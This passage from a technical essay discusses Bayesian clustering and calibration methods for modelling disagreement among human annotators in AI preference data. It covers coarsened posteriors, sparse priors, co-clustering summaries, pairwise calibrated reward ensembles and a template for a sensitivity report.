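Linked identities help when people remember and repeat their first answers, because the developer can compare one person's answers to different questions. Suppose people who choose a formal answer about cooking also tend to choose one about travel. If the developer codes each choice as +1 or −1 and the covariance between the two answers is 0.3, the two questions' values of τ must multiply to at least 0.09, so they can't both be below 0.3. People who always click on the first answer could produce the same pattern, so the developer should randomise the order of the answers. Linking answers reduces privacy, since one person's answers about religion, health and politics are much more sensitive together than apart.

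Adding an option to abstain takes less work, but a single button doesn't show why people use it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that researchers can work out how common ties and incomparable answers are by giving each its own button. Offering each person the option twice also shows whether the same people abstain each time, and whether people who abstain more often tend to favour a particular answer when they do choose.

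### Tolerating a slightly wrong model

More data can make the estimated number of groups worse if the model of each group is slightly wrong. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, address this with a coarsened posterior, which conditions on the model having produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data as in an ordinary posterior. They measure closeness by relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) and give the unknown distance an exponential prior with mean 1/M, where the analyst chooses M.

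In practice, the analyst can approximate this by raising the probability that the model gives to the data to the power

ζ = 1 / (1 + n/M),

where n is the number of people. The sample then counts as nζ people, which is close to n for small samples and never exceeds M. If M is 500, then 100 people count as 83, 10,000 count as 476 and a million count as just under 500.

Miller and Dunson illustrate the method with yes-or-no outcomes, and it applies equally to votes between two answers. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% prior probability to an exactly even split and wants to ignore distortions of about two percentage points, which corresponds to an M of 1,250. Answer A wins 51% of 100,000 comparisons, perhaps because it appeared first slightly more often. By their formulas, the ordinary posterior probability of an even split is less than one in a million, while the coarsened probability is 96%.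 If A wins 56% instead, the coarsened probability falls to 0.4%, so the method still detects a larger difference.

They also simulated two groups with skewed distributions and fitted a mixture of normal components. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior shifted towards more components, and at 10,000 observations it typically split the two groups into many small ones. The coarsened posterior concentrated on two components.

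The eventual number of groups, however, depends on M. In the earlier bell-curve population, an unlimited sample would give two groups if M were 200, three if it were 5,000 and four if it were 50,000. The analyst no longer has to worry about the sample size but must decide how large a model error to overlook. This is sometimes easy. In a time-series example with 10,000 observations, values of M from about 100 to 1,200 all strongly favoured the correct model. In a regression example, Miller and Dunson set M using the true answer, which nobody knows for real preferences. The coarsened intervals covered all six true coefficients and the ordinary ones only three, but some coarsened intervals were much wider than necessary.

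Limiting the evidence in this way makes small groups harder to detect. With an M of 500, a group that makes up 0.2% of the population never counts as more than one person, even if 2,000 of its members take part. The prior also keeps its influence as more people take part. With an M of 100, the two analysts who disagreed about the bullet-point group would be about as far apart after a million annotators as they were after a hundred. Coarsening is therefore reasonable for someone who distrusts the assumed shape of the groups and cares mainly about large ones, but it is a poor way to look for small ones.

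### Expecting few groups

Sparse priors, which use a very small Dirichlet setting, γ, to keep most components empty, reduce the number of surplus clusters more directly. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Malsiner-Walli (2018), in *From here to infinity*, give the prior probability that a person starts a new cluster. If there are N people and K components, and everyone else occupies t of the components, it is

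γ(K − t) / (N − 1 + γK).

Suppose 99 people are in one cluster. With ten components and a γ of 0.005, the odds are about 2,200 to 1 against the hundredth person starting a new cluster, compared with 99 to 1 under a Dirichlet process with an α of 1. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Malsiner-Walli used ten components and a γ of 0.005 on a categorical dataset about children's fear. The fitting algorithm started with all ten components occupied, but most soon emptied, and two became the most probable number of clusters.

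They then gave α in a Dirichlet-process mixture an equally sparse prior, and the two models found similar numbers of clusters. The number of clusters depended far more on how strongly the prior favoured few clusters than on whether the model had finitely or infinitely many components. An analyst who switches models without matching the priors may therefore attribute a difference to the model when it comes from the prior.

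A sparse prior assumes that the number of groups is moderate and stays so as more people take part. If that belief is wrong, the errors affect people with unusual tastes. Suppose members of the main group choose casual answers 10% of the time, and every rate is equally likely in a new group. For someone who always chooses casual answers, a new cluster becomes the more probable explanation after three answers under the Dirichlet process and after five under the sparse prior. The difference matters because the average person in the PRISM experiment with LoRe supplied fewer than four. Agreement among several sparse priors may also reflect the belief they share, as the galaxy data showed.

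### Reporting who belongs together

There are about 52 trillion ways to divide twenty people into groups, so a single grouping usually has a tiny posterior probability. An analyst can instead report, for each pair of people, the share of posterior draws in which they belong to the same cluster. This co-clustering probability doesn't depend on how the clusters are numbered, and a tiny surplus cluster with different members in each draw hardly affects it. For the mouse genes described earlier, these probabilities barely changed with α. A developer could use the co-clustering probability of two people to decide how much one person's feedback should count when predicting the other's choices.

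But the probability that each pair belongs together doesn't determine the probability that a larger group does. Suppose any two of three people have a 50% chance of belonging to the same cluster. If all three are together in half of the draws and all apart in the other half, the probability that all three belong together is 50%. If all three are together in only a quarter of the draws, and each remaining quarter has a different pair together without the third person, that probability is 25%. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) therefore calculates the probability that an entire set of observations belongs together. In one illustration with four clusters, these probabilities ranged from 79% to 92%.

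Another approach, proposed by Balocchi and Wade in *Beyond point estimation*, is to report several groupings with a weight for each. They drew data from two heavily overlapping normal groups and fitted a Dirichlet-process mixture. The posterior median was seven clusters, while standard ways of picking one representative grouping gave 1, 4 or 59. Their method looks for a few groupings that minimize the average distance from each posterior draw to the nearest grouping, and weights each grouping by the share of draws nearest to it. Here it returned one grouping with a single cluster and another with two, which are the two sensible readings of the data.

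These summaries have drawbacks too. A table of pair probabilities for the Irish college applicants would need 1.4 billion of them, and *Bayesian cluster analysis* (2015) found that such a table understates the uncertainty about the whole grouping. The summaries also describe a posterior under only one prior and one formula for the groups. If the formula is wrong, an analyst can get a pair probability of 99% for two people who have little in common.

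### Matching the votes without naming groups

Some developers can avoid sorting people into groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an ensemble of weighted reward functions and require only that the ensemble splits the same way people do. If 70% of annotators prefer a formal answer to a casual one, reward functions with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between these two shares, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers, is at most ε. Training requires votes from several annotators on each pair, but not their identities.

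Halpern and colleagues prove that even with one prompt and exact vote shares for every pair of answers, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP (roughly, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). Part of the difficulty is that vote shares constrain one another. For example, if everyone has a consistent ranking, A can't beat B, B beat C and C beat A with 70% of the vote each. Any ranking agrees with at most two of those results, so the three shares can't add up to more than 200%, and these add up to 210%. An efficient algorithm that always found perfect ensembles could also recognise impossible sets of shares, and researchers could use it to solve other problems already known to be hard.

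An approximate match needs only a small ensemble. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average squared error of ε. One way to form an ensemble is to use the reward functions of k annotators picked at random. If a share p of people prefer answer A, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So some ensemble of 25 functions must have an average squared error of 0.01 or less, equivalent to a typical gap of at most ten percentage points. A developer can't build the ensemble this way, though, because nobody observes the annotators' reward functions.

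An ensemble can also have an error of 0.01 while ignoring an entire minority. If 10% of people have the opposite preferences from everybody else, an ensemble that ignores them will be wrong by ten percentage points on every pair, a squared error of 0.01. Halpern and colleagues suggest removing outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with people much more often than the best single function does. In this population, the majority's function disagrees with people 10% of the time and the minority's disagrees 90% of the time, so the developer could delete the minority's function as an outlier.

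Halpern and colleagues trained the functions one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones and then adjusting all the weights. They used four datasets, three with human judgements and one with scores from other models. In many cases, ensembles of two to four functions matched held-out votes better than any single deterministic reward function could, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

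That is an easy test to pass. A deterministic function in effect predicts that everybody will choose the answer it scores higher. On MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators agree on an answer, so a function that favors that answer is off by 37 percentage points. A single Bradley–Terry reward can predict 63% exactly. The result is useful to a developer who wants to train a separate chatbot on each function, but it isn't evidence that the votes came from several kinds of people. The functions ranked new answers differently, but we would expect this because each was fitted to the others' errors.

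Matching vote shares therefore leaves the source of the disagreement unknown. Halpern and colleagues accept this and allow any ensemble that fits. They also assume that each annotator has a fixed ranking and never answers carelessly. If everybody prefers accurate answers but clicks on the inaccurate one 20% of the time, a calibrated ensemble will give 20% of its weight to functions that score inaccurate answers higher.

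How much harm this does depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. If users choose among the chatbots, they can avoid the inaccurate one. If the system picks a chatbot at random in proportion to the weights, which Halpern and colleagues also propose, a fifth of requests will go to a chatbot that nobody wants.

Two perfectly calibrated ensembles can lead to different products. Suppose people split 50/50 on every pair among a formal, a neutral and a casual answer. One ensemble could have two equally weighted functions, one that ranks the answers formal, neutral, casual and one that ranks them in reverse. Another could have two equally weighted functions that rank them neutral, formal, casual and the reverse. Both ensembles match the split on every pair, but a developer who builds one chatbot per function would offer formal and casual styles with the first, and neutral and casual styles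 with the second. Halpern and colleagues note that choosing between such ensembles would take richer data, such as rankings. Their method does protect conclusions that depend only on how people split on each pair, because those figures don't depend on any assumption about the number or size of groups.

### Writing a sensitivity report

When none of these remedies is affordable, a developer can at least show readers which conclusions depend on the assumptions. A short report could follow five steps:

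1. Before fitting anything, name the decision, the rule for making it and any threshold.
2. Say whether the data include repeated answers, abstentions or linked identities, and list the quantities they leave open.
3. State a range for the number of groups, their sizes, and the spread of preferences within and between them. Include the noise level and the strongest preference that anyone might plausibly have.
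4. Refit the model under combinations of these settings, and set aside versions that clearly fail to reproduce the data.
5. For each conclusion, report whether it reverses, where it reverses, and what data would settle it.

The prior designed by Page and colleagues makes the third step easier for the number of groups, because the analyst can directly raise or lower its limit on the number of clusters. For other mixture models, the R package fipp calculates how many clusters a prior implies for a given sample size. Combinations matter in the fourth step because two settings that look harmless separately can change the answer together, as with the galaxies.

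Here is what such a report might contain for the 70% of anonymous annotators who chose a formal answer. The last row comes from the separate example with ten annotators whose types the analyst could see.

| Conclusion | Does it reverse? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal answer wins a majority of choices | No | Already settled |
| The formal answer has the higher average reward | Yes, if some people may prefer the casual answer by more than about 7.7 | Evidence about how strongly people feel |
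| Users differ enough to justify a choice of styles | Yes: τ is 0 with one group and 0.48 with two opposed groups | Asking the same people again |
| A bullet-point group probably exists | Yes: the posterior is 37% or 84%, depending on the prior | About a hundred annotators |

The ranges are worth checking before the conclusions, because a different range can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. If the developer had assumed that nobody's preference exceeds 5, the second row would be "No".
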